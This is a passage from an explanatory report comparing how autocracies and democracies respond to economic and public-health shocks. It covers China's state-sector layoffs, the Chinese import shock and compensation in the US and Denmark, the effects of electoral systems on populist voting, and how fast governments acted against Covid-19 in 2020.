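The leadership meanwhile created relief that did not depend on the employer. Under the minimum livelihood guarantee, or *dibao*, cities topped up the incomes of households below a local poverty line. In mid-1998 it reached about two million people, while Solinger estimates that nearly 20 million city residents were destitute. By the end of 2002 it covered more than 20 million. The payments were meagre, but they went to people whose firms had collapsed as well as to those with the right certificate. Solinger attributes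 the government's interest in welfare largely to its fear of unrest.

China therefore cut jobs much faster than it provided relief. The cuts took effect within months of the 1997 congress, but relief took about five years longer to reach most of the urban poor, because it needed money and local offices that an order from Beijing could not create. The cuts also lasted. Hurst reports that they slowed from about 2005 and almost stopped with the stimulus programme of 2008, by which time more than 60 per cent of state-sector jobs had gone. That durability is weaker evidence of public acceptance than it would be in a democracy, because people who had lost their jobs could not vote for a party that promised to restore them, and those who organised risked prison.

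### Growth and collapse under other autocracies

China laid off these workers while its economy was growing by more than 7 per cent a year, according to official figures. Many other autocracies have faced shocks without such growth. Imam and Temple (2023), in *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, studied how long downturns last in 124 countries, excluding most of the former Soviet bloc and countries that were already rich in the 1970s. They divided the years from 1971 to 2016 into five-year periods and classified each as growth, stagnation or collapse. A collapse meant that output per person fell by at least 5 per cent over three to five years. They calculated how often countries moved from each condition to the others between one period and the next.

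An autocracy in collapse had a 0.53 chance of still being an autocracy in collapse in the next period. The equivalent figure for a democracy was 0.25. The underlying counts are 136 of 274 cases and 8 of 33, or 0.50 and 0.24, so the study's rounding method raises the first figure a little. If those chances stayed constant, the average collapse would last about ten years in an autocracy and six to seven in a democracy. Stagnation also turned into collapse about three times as often under autocracy.

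The gap is large, though the democratic figure is based on only 33 cases. Wars or weak states could explain part of the difference, and Imam and Temple do not claim that autocracy causes longer collapses. They also point out that autocracies tend to exaggerate their output, so the true gap may be wider.

Autocracies also differ from one another in economic growth far more than democracies do. In *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, Knutsen (2018) calculated average growth per person for each decade since 1790, using data on more than 180 countries.

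| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly growth | 1.0 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Yearly growth at the 5th percentile | −2.7 per cent | −0.5 per cent |

The standard deviation measures how widely the decades are spread around the average. The bottom row shows that income per person fell by about a quarter or more in one autocratic decade in twenty. Decades of very fast growth, like China's, were also more common under autocracy. The pattern is less certain when Knutsen compares each country only with itself over time, because one of the two measures of democracy then no longer has a statistically significant link to steadier growth.

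Some of this variation corresponds to whether a party or an individual rules. Knutsen found that the economies of single-party regimes grew about one percentage point a year faster than those of personalist ones. More surprisingly, autocracies whose legislatures could check the ruler grew no faster than others, and if anything slightly slower.

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, examined the same distinction over the years 1960 to 2010. Average yearly growth was 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.3 per cent in autocracies with strong institutions and 1.4 per cent in personalist autocracies. They controlled for lasting differences between countries, worldwide shocks and, because regimes often fall during slumps, each country's recent growth. On two of their six measures of personal rule, a change from democracy to personalist autocracy was associated with income about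 1 per cent lower within a year. They found a smaller and uncertain penalty on a third measure and none on the other three.

The choice of measure matters so much because the six measures often disagree about which regimes are personalist, even about Mao's. The more consistent result is that autocracies with strong institutions grew about as fast as democracies. China after Mao belongs mostly to that group, so its growth is weak evidence for what one-man rule can do. The data also end before Xi Jinping's move towards personal rule.

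### Which governments fall in a crisis

The political scientists Minxin Pei and David Adesnik studied whether governments survived 93 economic crises in Asia and Latin America between 1945 and 1998, each with inflation above 15 per cent and a stagnant or shrinking economy. *Will the International Economic Crisis Undermine Struggling Democracies?* (Brower and Carothers, 2009) reports their finding that the crises contributed to a change of regime in 30 cases, usually after a delay of eighteen months or more.

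| Type of regime | Crises | Ended in regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 40 | 10 |
| Restricted democracy or military regime | 34 | 17 |
| One-party regime | 10 | 0 |

The government changed in sixteen of the forty democratic crises, which let voters punish politicians without overthrowing the system. In the ten crises under one-party rule, neither the government nor the regime fell. Brower and Carothers suggest that the ruling parties in these regimes are more centralised, have strong police forces and use patronage to bind important groups to them.

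Ten cases are too few to show that these regimes are invulnerable. If each regime's true risk of falling were one in four, all ten would still survive about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also leaves out Eastern Europe, where several communist parties fell in 1989 after years of economic trouble. Even a regime that is safe may owe its safety to its police, so survival is poor evidence of legitimacy.

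### The information problem

A government has to learn that a policy is failing before it can correct it. In an autocracy, the people who know are often subordinates whose careers depend on good results, or citizens who could be punished for complaining. Each official makes the results look a little better before reporting them upward, so the ruler makes decisions using figures that nobody below believes. The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for a version of this problem, in which rulers can find out less about what people think as people fear them more.

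The worst case was Mao's Great Leap Forward. From 1958 local officials reported enormous harvests to please their superiors, and the state took grain from the villages as if the harvests were real. Tens of millions of people starved. The layoff statistics were a milder case, in which managers and city officials reported whatever number caused them the least trouble. The economist Luis Martínez found similar exaggeration in national accounts. By comparing reported growth with satellite measurements of night-time light, which governments find harder to fake, he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

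Autocrats know about the problem and have ways to reduce it. China's officials receive internal publications that are franker than the public press. One reported that 27 per cent of laid-off workers had found new work by mid-1999, while a public announcement gave 42 per cent for the year. The government also accepts petitions and tolerates some local protest. In 2013 Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors deleted posts that might bring people onto the streets but left up a good deal of harsh criticism. Such criticism can show leaders which local officials are failing. These channels work less well when the mistake is the leader's own, because few people will risk reporting it.

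### Measuring support when people may be afraid

Researchers trying to measure legitimacy, like rulers, have difficulty telling whether people's stated support is sincere. In ordinary surveys, more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents say they support the central government or the party. Some may mean it, but others may say so because they worry about who will read their answers.

A list experiment tries to remove the risk. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and give the first a list of, say, three harmless statements. The second group sees the same three plus "I support the Communist Party". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so no individual reveals an opinion of the party. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, the extra statement must account for the difference of 0.6, so about 60 per cent support the party.

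Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick published two such experiments in 2024. Support for the party was above 90 per cent when they asked directly, and between 50 and 70 per cent when they used lists. They treat the 50 to 70 per cent range as a maximum, because some people may not trust the list either. In 2019 Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg also found that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese regime, by about 25 percentage points.

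List experiments also have flaws. Their estimates are imprecise because each is a difference between two averages, and respondents who hurry may undercount a longer list even when nothing on it is sensitive, which would make support look lower than it is. A gap between the two methods does not prove that respondents are afraid, since people also give agreeable answers out of politeness or habit. Daniela Stockmann, Ashley Esarey and Jie Zhang argued in 2018 that fear is a poor explanation for why people in China overstate their political trust. Still, the gaps are large enough that a 90 per cent approval rating should not count as evidence that 90 per cent of people approve.

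### Support earned by results

An autocracy can still have real support. Even the list experiments found that at least half of Chinese respondents backed the party, more than many elected governments can expect. Timothy Frye and colleagues used the same method in Russia in 2015 and found support for Putin within about ten percentage points of the 80 per cent or more that ordinary polls reported.

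The usual explanation is performance, which Scharpf calls output legitimacy. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jessie Turiel analysed eight rounds of face-to-face surveys in China between 2003 and 2016, with more than 31,000 respondents. Satisfaction with the central government was high throughout, rising from 86 to 93 per cent. Satisfaction with township government, the lowest level, rose from 44 to 70 per cent, and gains were larger in poorer inland areas, where the state had expanded health insurance and other services. Fear alone is unlikely to explain the answers, since more than half of respondents criticised their local officials in 2003. But criticising a township is much safer than criticising Beijing, so the surveys are better evidence about local government than about the party's leaders.

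Support that depends on results is also exposed to a shock that ends them, as Suharto found in 1998.

National approval is also a poor guide to the views of the workers the reform hurt. Marc Blecher, a political scientist who interviewed workers in Tianjin in the late 1990s, found that many accepted the market as fair even when they had done badly under it. Solinger heard much more bitterness in Wuhan and suggests several reasons for the difference. Blecher spoke to both employed and laid-off workers, while Solinger met mainly laid-off workers scraping a living on the streets. Wuhan may also have been worse off than Tianjin, and Solinger spoke to workers there a little later, when more people were competing for the same work.

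## The surge of Chinese imports: lost jobs, compensation and the vote in democracies

While China's state firms were cutting jobs, its private and foreign-owned factories were hiring, and they exported much of what they made. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8 per cent in 2000 to 15.1 per cent in 2010 (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, *Importing Political Polarization?*, 2020). Many workers in rich countries who lost their jobs as a result never found others, although most economists had expected them to do so fairly soon and had expected those countries to gain overall.

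Western governments had spent years negotiating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, so they could see this shock coming. The case is therefore more useful for comparing whether help reached the people who lost out, and how people in the affected places then voted, than for comparing how fast governments decided.

### How economists measured the shock

The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson set the standard method in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. They then calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports:

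*exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × national growth in Chinese imports per worker in that industry)*

Two hypothetical towns each have 10,000 workers, including 2,000 in manufacturing. In the first, all 2,000 make furniture. In the second, 100 make furniture and 1,900 process food. If Chinese furniture imports grow by $10,000 for every furniture worker in the country and food imports do not grow, exposure is $2,000 per worker in the first town and $100 in the second, although both towns have the same number of manufacturing workers.

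Imports can also rise because American demand grows. If Americans buy more houses, they need more furniture, so imports grow while local furniture makers also do well, which hides part of the damage from Chinese competition. Autor, Dorn and Hanson therefore used the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, as an instrument, a stand-in that isolates one cause. Import growth that all these countries shared probably came from Chinese factories becoming cheaper and better. The method would give misleading results if something else, such as automation, had hit the same industries in every rich country at the same time.

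They found that an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker over ten years lowered the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. On this estimate, the share in the invented furniture town would fall about 1.1 points more than in the food town, and Chinese imports explain roughly a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. A later paper by Daron Acemoglu and others, which also counted job losses at suppliers and local shops, estimated the total loss at 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

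The national totals are less certain than the local effects, because the method only measures how much worse exposed areas did than sheltered ones, and a national figure needs further assumptions. Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu argued in 2019 that jobs from growing American exports largely offset the losses up to 2007. The shock also differed between countries. German firms sold machinery and cars to China and eastern Europe, and Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and Jens Suedekum estimated that trade with both added about 440,000 jobs in Germany between 1988 and 2008.

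### How slowly places recovered

Autor, Dorn and Hanson reexamined the effects of Chinese imports in 2021 and found that few people who lost their jobs had moved away. In the usual economic models, these workers move to a growing industry or city. Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but the share of people in work was still depressed in the exposed areas in 2019.

In 2025 they and two co-authors published a follow-up that traced individual workers. By then the number of jobs in the exposed areas had more than recovered, but most of the new jobs went to people who had been too young to work when the factories closed. Many were women, immigrants, Hispanic Americans or graduates, and they worked in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, often for low pay. Few of the former factory workers took these jobs. Something similar had happened in the British coalfields, where employment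 partly recovered but the new jobs went mostly to people other than the men who had lost theirs.

A place's recovery is therefore a poor measure of how its people fared. A government that tracked only the number of local jobs could have concluded by the late 2010s that the problem had gone away on its own.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States

The United States already had a law to help these workers. Congress had created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted support for cutting tariffs. A group of laid-off workers, or someone acting for them, petitioned the Labor Department, whose investigators decided whether trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. Workers who qualified could retrain at public expense. In the programme's later form, they could draw income support for up to two and a half years, including ordinary unemployment benefit,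 if they were in training for most of that time. Workers over 50 who took a worse-paid job could instead claim half the difference in pay for two years, up to $10,000.

Very little Trade Adjustment Assistance reached the places hit by Chinese imports. *The China Syndrome* estimates that each extra $1,000 of import exposure per worker raised government transfers by about $58 a year per resident. Trade Adjustment Assistance accounted for about 23 cents of that, disability insurance for more than $8, and medical programmes for more still, so most of the compensation came from schemes that Congress had designed for other purposes. Trade Adjustment Assistance was still small in the 2021 fiscal year, when the Labor Department certified roughly 107,000 workers and Congress provided about $630 million.

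The help may have benefited those who received it. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to strict ones. Those who won approval earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. An official evaluation in 2012 found instead that participants were earning less than similar workers after four years. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because chance largely determined who got in, whereas people who choose to retrain may differ from those who do not.

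Congress extended the programme to service workers in 2009, let that extension lapse early in 2011, restored most of it later that year and renewed the programme in 2015. Congress did not renew the programme again, and from July 2022 the Labor Department could no longer certify new groups of workers. The expiry date reversed the usual effect of veto players. The House, the Senate and the president all had to agree to keep the programme, so any of them could end it by doing nothing.

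Members of Congress may also have had little to gain from a larger programme. In *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, Kim and Gulotty (2024) studied the programme's electoral effects between 1990 and 2007. They found that compensation reduced incumbents' votes in areas that trade had hit only lightly. They argue that voters there receive money but also learn from the payments that nearby jobs are being lost to trade, which voters in hard-hit areas already know.

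Most earlier research finds instead that compensation wins support for incumbents and reduces opposition to trade (see the studies reviewed in *Compensating the losers*, Dür, Huber and Mateo 2026). Both results can hold if the effect depends on how much voters already know. If Kim and Gulotty are right, a government that prepares early for an expected shock takes a political risk, because its first payments will go to places where most people have not yet noticed a problem.

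Dür and colleagues also asked 625 legislators in 19 European countries, and members of the public in three of them, how governments should respond to losses from trade. Both groups broadly favoured infrastructure projects and tax cuts and were divided over subsidies and tariffs. The public liked tax cuts and tariffs somewhat more than the legislators did, but the gap was too small to explain the backlash against trade. A bigger problem may be that infrastructure projects and tax cuts do little to directly help a machinist who has just lost a job.

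### Flexicurity in Denmark

Denmark, which by 2025 had the EU's highest share of firms using AI, offers laid-off workers the same help whether they lost their jobs because of trade, a new machine or bad management. Workers do not have to prove that imports were to blame, so no investigation is needed, and the government does not have to predict which kind of shock is coming.

The Danish system, known as flexicurity, has three parts that developed at different times:

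- Employers can dismiss staff fairly easily. Their right to do so goes back to a settlement with the unions in 1899.
- Unemployment funds, most of them linked to unions and heavily subsidised by the state, pay members up to 90 per cent of their former earnings. A ceiling means that low-paid workers get close to that, while someone on average pay gets nearer 60 per cent.
- Job centres and colleges offer retraining and help with finding work, and unemployed people must take part to keep their benefits.

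The last part dates mainly from a 1993 reform. A committee that included unions and employers spent 1991 and 1992 preparing it, a coalition led by the Social Democrats passed it in 1993, and it took effect in January 1994. The decision lag was about two years and the implementation lag about six months. Unemployment fell from about 12 per cent in 1993 to about 5 per cent by 2000, though a strong economy helped, and new leave and early-retirement schemes took some people off the unemployment register. In the 2010s Denmark spent about 2 per cent of its national income on retraining and similar programmes, while the United States spent about 0.1 per cent.

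Danish workers who lose their jobs do comparatively well. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues (2023) used the same method to follow people through mass layoffs in seven European countries. Earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because fewer people there found new work. Sweden has much stricter rules on dismissal than Denmark, so easy firing is unlikely to explain why laid-off workers do better in both countries. Retraining, benefits or simply a healthier labour market are more plausible reasons.

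Chinese imports hurt some Danish workers despite flexicurity. The economist Hâle Utar studied Danish textile workers after Europe began removing its quotas on Chinese clothing in 2002. For years, those at more exposed firms earned less and spent less time in work than similar workers at less exposed firms. Many moved into services, but this was harder for those whose education was specific to manufacturing.

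The benefits were also less secure than their reputation suggests. In 2010 Lars Løkke Rasmussen's centre-right minority government cut the maximum period from four years to two, in a deficit-cutting package agreed after brief negotiations with the radical-right Danish People's Party. Officials expected a few thousand people a year to run out of benefits, but tens of thousands did in 2013. Parliament passed several temporary extensions before a commission and a broader agreement in 2015 revised the rules, keeping the two-year limit but adding ways to extend it. Consensus democracies can also make quick decisions based on bad forecasts, especially about people who have little say in the talks.

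### How electoral systems change the response

Denmark and the United States differ in far more than their electoral rules, so comparing them cannot show the effect of those rules. *Risks at Work* (Cusack, Iversen and Rehm, 2006) examined government transfers to households in 16 rich democracies between 1960 and 1995. It assumed that all 16 faced broadly the same shocks, such as the oil crises and the decline of industry, and estimated how much more some governments raised spending in response. Each country had its own baseline, so the results concern changes in spending rather than lasting differences in its level.

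| Comparison | Rise in transfers, 1960–95, as a percentage of GDP |
|---|---|
| Majoritarian elections | 3.7 |
| Proportional elections | 8.4 |
| Least vocational training | 4.2 |
| Most vocational training | 11.0 |
| Right-wing governments | 4.5 |
| Centre and left-wing governments | 7.0 |

A simple account of risk explains the effect of training. A bookkeeper can take general skills to almost any employer, but a worker who spent years learning to run one kind of loom may find another job only at much lower pay. The loom worker therefore has more reason to want insurance from the state. Countries that train many people for particular trades have more voters in this position.

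In this account, proportional elections tend to produce coalitions of the centre and left, which represent the people most at risk. Parties in these systems also expect to be in and out of coalitions for decades, so they can make promises that outlast one election. Such promises matter because employed voters will pay for unemployment insurance only if it is likely to exist when they need it.

The size of the gap is uncertain. It shrinks from 4.8 to 3.5 per cent of GDP when Cusack and colleagues take account of the previous year's spending. Only a handful of the 16 countries were majoritarian. The estimates test one feature at a time, and many countries with proportional elections also have extensive vocational training, so the two effects overlap. The figures also do not measure how quickly governments responded, and the study leaves open whether federalism and second chambers slow the response.

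A later study complicates the contrast between proportional and majoritarian systems. Iversen and Soskice (2015), in *Democratic Limits to Redistribution*, argue that majoritarian countries once looked after low-skilled workers better because of how factories worked. Skilled and semi-skilled workers on an assembly line depended on each other, and either group could stop production, so unions could win decent pay and protection for both. Semi-skilled workers were also numerous and close to the middle of the income scale, so both large parties competed for their votes.

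Computers and the shift to services broke this link. Software replaced much of the routine work, and many people who would once have worked on an assembly line now clean offices or serve food. They have little power to disrupt other people's work, and they are no longer near the middle of the electorate. A party that needs the median voter to win a majority now has more to gain from skilled workers and professionals, who would pay for help to the low-skilled but expect to receive little of it. On this theory, whatever their leaders believed, majoritarian governments of both left and right came to offer less compensation.

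Proportional systems give low-skilled workers another chance, because their party may be needed in a coalition. Whether it is needed depends on the strength of the right. If better-off voters have their own conservative or liberal party, a centre party can join the left and make those voters pay. This has been common in the Nordic countries. If better-off voters instead belong to a large Christian democratic party that also includes skilled workers, as in Germany, that party has already settled on a compromise near the centre, so a centre party can work with it and doesn't need the low-skilled workers' party.

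Iversen and Soskice tested this with data on spending on unemployment benefits and job programmes from the 1980s to 2009. They measured shocks in two ways, as anything that affected all the countries in a given year and as each country's own loss of industrial jobs. The table shows how strongly governments responded to a shock, with the response in majoritarian systems set at 1.

| Type of system | Response to common shocks | Response to loss of industrial jobs |
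|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | 1 | 1 |
| Proportional, strong independent right | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Proportional, weak independent right | 0.8 | −0.4 |

So if a common shock led majoritarian governments to raise spending by 0.1 per cent of GDP, governments in the Nordic group would raise it by nearly 0.6 per cent. The figures leave out payments that rise automatically when people lose their jobs, which are larger in continental Europe than in majoritarian countries. The negative number therefore means governments reduced discretionary help, while many laid-off workers still received decent benefits under existing rules.

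The result depends heavily on how the shock is measured, as the difference between 5.6 and 2.3 shows. The countries with a strong independent right are also mostly Nordic, with strong unions, large public sectors and high trust. Iversen and Soskice control for changes in union membership, but they cannot fully separate the effect of the party system from the effects of other features the Nordic countries share. Their result is still a good reason not to expect proportional elections alone to produce generous compensation.

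### What the shock did to votes

In the United States, Autor and colleagues found that between 2004 and 2016, greater exposure to Chinese imports increased an area's viewing of Fox News, a conservative channel. It also increased political donations from people on the far left and far right, but not from moderates. From 2010 to 2016, more exposed districts were more likely to elect a Republican to Congress, usually a conservative one. Majority-white counties shifted toward conservative Republicans and majority-nonwhite counties toward liberal Democrats, while moderate Democrats lost support in both.

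The Republicans gained these seats even though imports had only a small effect on their share of the congressional vote, and in some years a negative one. They did better in competitive districts, where a few votes decide the winner. In a separate note on the 2016 presidential election, the same economists calculated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so many other things could also have changed the result. Autor and colleagues call their overall evidence strong but not definitive.

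In western Europe the shock helped radical-right parties. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2017) applied the American method to 76 elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. They compared regions within the same country at the same election, using Chinese exports to the United States as the instrument. A region at the 75th percentile of exposure gave the radical right about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote than one at the 25th percentile, a modest but real difference given the average share of 5 per cent. The estimate ranges from about 0.5 to 1 point when they allow for different regional trends, such as those linked to immigration or the size of the service sector.

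The change extended beyond factory workers. In surveys of about 60,000 voters, people in service jobs and the public sector moved towards the radical right about as much as others in the same region. They were apparently reacting to the decline of their area. Compensation paid only to people who lost their jobs would miss many of these voters.

Colantone and Stanig offer an explanation for why such voters turned right when left-wing parties were promising more generous benefits. Governments had asked people to accept free trade and promised to help those who lost from it. That help depends on future politicians keeping the promise, and it is harder to pay for when firms can move to countries with lower taxes. Once voters stop believing the promise, a tariff looks more reliable, even if it costs the country more. The Dutch federations solved the same problem of trust by meeting every year.

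Italy was especially vulnerable because so many of its firms made clothes, shoes and furniture. In *Low-wage import competition and populist backlash*, Barone and Kreuter (2021) compared about 8,000 Italian municipalities over the elections from 1992 to 2013. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, about $145 per worker each year, raised the populist share of the vote by 0.4 points a year, or nearly two points over a five-year parliament. Exposed places also lost jobs and income, and their residents bought fewer new cars.

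Local public spending seems to have weakened the link between Chinese imports and populist votes in Italy, though the evidence is mixed. Italy has no complete figures on public spending by municipality, so Barone and Kreuter used three substitutes. The first was each place's estimated share of national spending on health, education and social protection, and faster growth in that spending clearly weakened the link. The second was based on all national spending, and its effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The third was municipal budgets, which cover less than a tenth of local public services, and it showed no clear pattern.

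Automation has had similar effects. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig examined the spread of industrial robots in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure each person's exposure, they estimated which jobs that person would probably have held before the robots arrived, based on age, sex, education and region. Current jobs would have been misleading, because someone displaced by a robot may now drive a taxi. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to immigration and trade. The effects on economic distress and political dissatisfaction were hard to see in regional averages, because robots made some people in a region better off and others worse off.

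### Votes for radical parties and trust in the system

Most of the countries in the European study used proportional elections, so such elections did not prevent the reaction. The study cannot show whether they reduced it, because it only compares regions with others in the same country. The political scientists Duane Swank and Hans-Georg Betz compared countries, using 83 elections in the 1980s and 1990s. They found that openness to trade was linked to more support for the radical right, but that the link was weaker where the welfare state covered everyone.

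Proportional rules also make it easier for people to vote for radical parties. Britain used winner-takes-all rules for European Parliament elections until 1994 and proportional rules from 1999. Michael Becher, Irene Menéndez González and Daniel Stegmueller estimated that the switch raised the vote share of right-wing populists by about 12 to 13.5 percentage points, many times the effect of a large difference in exposure to Chinese imports.

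The new rules did not cause job losses, so much of that increase probably came from voters who had previously seen a populist vote as wasted. Some of it may be new support, since seats in the European Parliament gave the UK Independence Party (UKIP) money and publicity. Either way, a higher populist vote in a proportional system is weak evidence that citizens there are angrier than citizens in a majoritarian system.

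Winner-takes-all elections kept populist parties small in national parliaments, but their voters still influenced the larger parties. In 2015 UKIP won 12.6 per cent of the British vote and one seat out of 650. The Conservatives, who were losing voters to UKIP, had already promised a referendum on leaving the European Union. In other work, Colantone and Stanig found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave in 2016. In the United States, Trump first had to win over one of the two large parties, and that party then controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. A radical party in a proportional system usually needs coalition partners to govern, and they can refuse or set conditions.

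Votes can shift sharply while trust in democracy stays high, as happened in Denmark. The Danish People's Party won 21 per cent of the vote in 2015 and became the second-largest party in parliament. Four years later it fell below 9 per cent, after other parties had adopted much of its immigration policy. Throughout this period, Danes were among the Europeans most satisfied with how their democracy worked. Many of the party's voters seem to have accepted the political system but wanted different policies.

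Other signs point more directly to a loss of legitimacy. In Italy, the increase in import exposure that raised the populist vote also raised the share of blank and spoiled ballots and lowered turnout, each by a little under half a percentage point over a five-year parliament. People who stay home or spoil their ballots are withdrawing from the contest, though some may just be bored or busy. Refusing to accept a result is more serious. After the 2020 American election, about two-thirds of Republicans told pollsters that Joe Biden had not won legitimately. Nobody has shown that imports contributed much to this belief, and Trump's claims of fraud are a more obvious cause.

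Proportional systems may be better at keeping the consent of voters whose party loses. Christopher Anderson and Christine Guillory compared 1990 surveys from eleven European democracies and found that people who had voted for losing parties were more satisfied with democracy in consensus systems than in majoritarian ones. Winners were somewhat less satisfied in consensus systems. In 2020 a Cambridge team led by Roberto Foa combined surveys from around the world and found that dissatisfaction with democracy had risen sharply since the 1990s in Britain and the United States, while satisfaction was at or near record levels in Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

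But dissatisfaction also rose steeply in Greece, Spain and Italy after the 2008 financial crisis. Greece and Spain had proportional elections throughout, though with rules that favour large parties. Their governments cut benefits and public services while unemployment was rising past 20 per cent. Foreign creditors set some of the terms for these cuts, and electing a new government did little to change those terms.

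## The pandemic of 2020 as a test of decision speed

The earlier shocks reached countries at different times and in different forms, so a quick government may have had better institutions or just an easier problem. In 2020, almost every government faced the same problem within weeks. Fewer than five countries had reported a case of Covid-19 by mid-January, about 100 had by 11 March, and 150 had by the first week of April. Medical experts broadly agreed on what governments could do. A team at Oxford University recorded each government's measures day by day and combined them into a stringency index from 0 (no restrictions) to 100.

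Chiplunkar and Das (2020), in *Political Institutions and Policy Responses During a Crisis*, call the pandemic a rare opportunity to compare political institutions. They add that no country's leaders were prepared, so learning from past shocks should not distort the comparison. That goes too far, because Taiwan had been through SARS in 2003 and South Korea through MERS, a related disease, in 2015. The early months also tested only how fast governments could take steps that need a single order, such as closing schools, which is much easier than negotiating a wage bargain or building a training system.

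### Did democracies or autocracies act faster?

Studies using these records disagree on whether democracies or autocracies responded faster. *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2025) found that democracies locked down sooner than autocracies. *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus* (Piazza and Stronko, 2020) found that autocracies were quicker to reach their strictest measures. *Institutional and cultural determinants of speed of government responses during COVID-19 pandemic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021) and *Do institutions matter in a crisis?* (Schmotz and Tansey, 2023) both found that democracy had no significant effect. Chiplunkar and Das found that autocracies led only until the first case.

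| Evidence | Countries | Measure of speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallerberg and Wehner | 188 | Timing of lockdown | Democracies sooner |
| Dates of school closures | 170 | Days from 28 January to the first closure | Democracies 8 to 11 days sooner |
| Piazza and Stronko | 121 | Days from the 100th case to the strictest measures | "Free" countries 5 to 6 days later |
| Chen and colleagues | Those with survey data on culture | Rise in stringency from 1 January | No effect of democracy |
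| Chiplunkar and Das | 125 | Stringency in the weeks around the first case | Autocracies stricter before it, democracies level within a week |
| Schmotz and Tansey | 186 | Timing of eleven separate measures from 30 January | Almost no difference |

Some of the disagreement comes from when the clock starts. Suppose the virus reaches a democracy early and an autocracy later:

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
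|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 March | 20 March |
| Schools close | 12 March | 15 March |
| 100th case | 14 March | 4 April |
| Strictest measures | 24 March | 9 April |

The democracy closes its schools three days before the autocracy does and reaches its strictest measures sixteen days before it. But the democracy closes its schools eleven days after its first case, while the autocracy closes them five days before its own first case. The democracy reaches its strictest measures ten days after its hundredth case, compared with five days for the autocracy.

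The virus tended to arrive early in rich countries with heavy international travel, many of them democracies. Governments that it reached later had already seen the hospitals of northern Italy overflow. A government that tests few people, or hides its results, also records its first and hundredth cases late, which makes its response look faster than it was.

A country's ranking depends as much on the end point chosen for measuring speed as on the starting point. On Piazza and Stronko's measure, China was the slowest of 121 countries because it reached its highest stringency score 67 days after its hundredth case. Taiwan was the fastest, reaching its highest score 25 days before its hundredth case. Chen and colleagues rank China and Taiwan far ahead of everyone else. For each day from 1 January to 30 April, they calculated what percentage of its own maximum a country had reached and divided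 that by the number of days since the start of the year. They then averaged the results. A country at half its maximum scores 2.5 on day 20 but only 0.6 on day 80, so the method strongly favours places that the virus reached in January.

Neither measure accounts for how strict the maximum was, so a government that quickly adopted a weak policy and stopped there would count as fast. Nicaragua's strictness score, for example, never rose above 11.9. Piazza and Stronko found no difference between regimes in how strict their measures became. They still advise democracies to work against their own checks and balances in a crisis, but a gap of five or six days that depends on how time is measured is weak evidence for that advice.

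School closures provide a cleaner test. Most governments could order them without a new law, and by 7 April all of the 170 countries except Nicaragua had done so. Comparing countries that found their first case on the same day also removes much of the timing problem. In that comparison, a country about as democratic as Chile closed its schools 8 to 11 days sooner than one about as democratic as Turkey, after allowing for region and the spread of the virus. Competition for office explained the difference better than turnout did, perhaps because leaders who could lose an election feared being blamed for deaths. Formal checks on the executive had no measurable effect.

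Closing schools late was sometimes a sign of competence. Countries with more effective bureaucracies waited longer to close schools and were quicker to introduce testing and contact tracing. El Salvador closed its schools on 11 March, before its first case, and President Nayib Bukele cited the country's low capacity. Singapore tested and traced from January and kept its schools open for 75 days after its first case. Britain also relied on its experts and waited 47 days, with much worse results. Hallerberg and Wehner found that countries whose health minister was a doctor were less likely to lock down, and suggest that these ministers helped hesitant leaders justify delay.

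The type of restriction also mattered. Democracies were no quicker than autocracies to order people to stay at home, which limits freedom more than closing a school does. *Rights and Deaths* (Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski, 2020) compared governments at the same stages of the epidemic and found that the most solidly democratic were particularly slow to restrict rights. Many of them adopted the same measures as autocracies once the threat of death became severe enough.

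Schmotz and Tansey give the best reason to doubt that any of these differences is large. They ran 3,696 versions of their analysis, with different controls, definitions of democracy and starting dates, and found almost no effect of regime type on either restrictions or economic support. Some gaps appeared in simple comparisons but vanished once they controlled for things like wealth and the quality of government. (If democracy itself improves the quality of government, those controls would hide part of its effect.)

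The type of regime probably moved the date of restrictions by no more than a week or two, earlier or later depending on the measure. Governments shared a much longer delay. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, and most governments did not close schools until the middle of March. Even a week mattered, though, because cases in much of Europe were doubling every three or four days, so waiting a week could mean about four times as many infections.

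### Coalitions and federations

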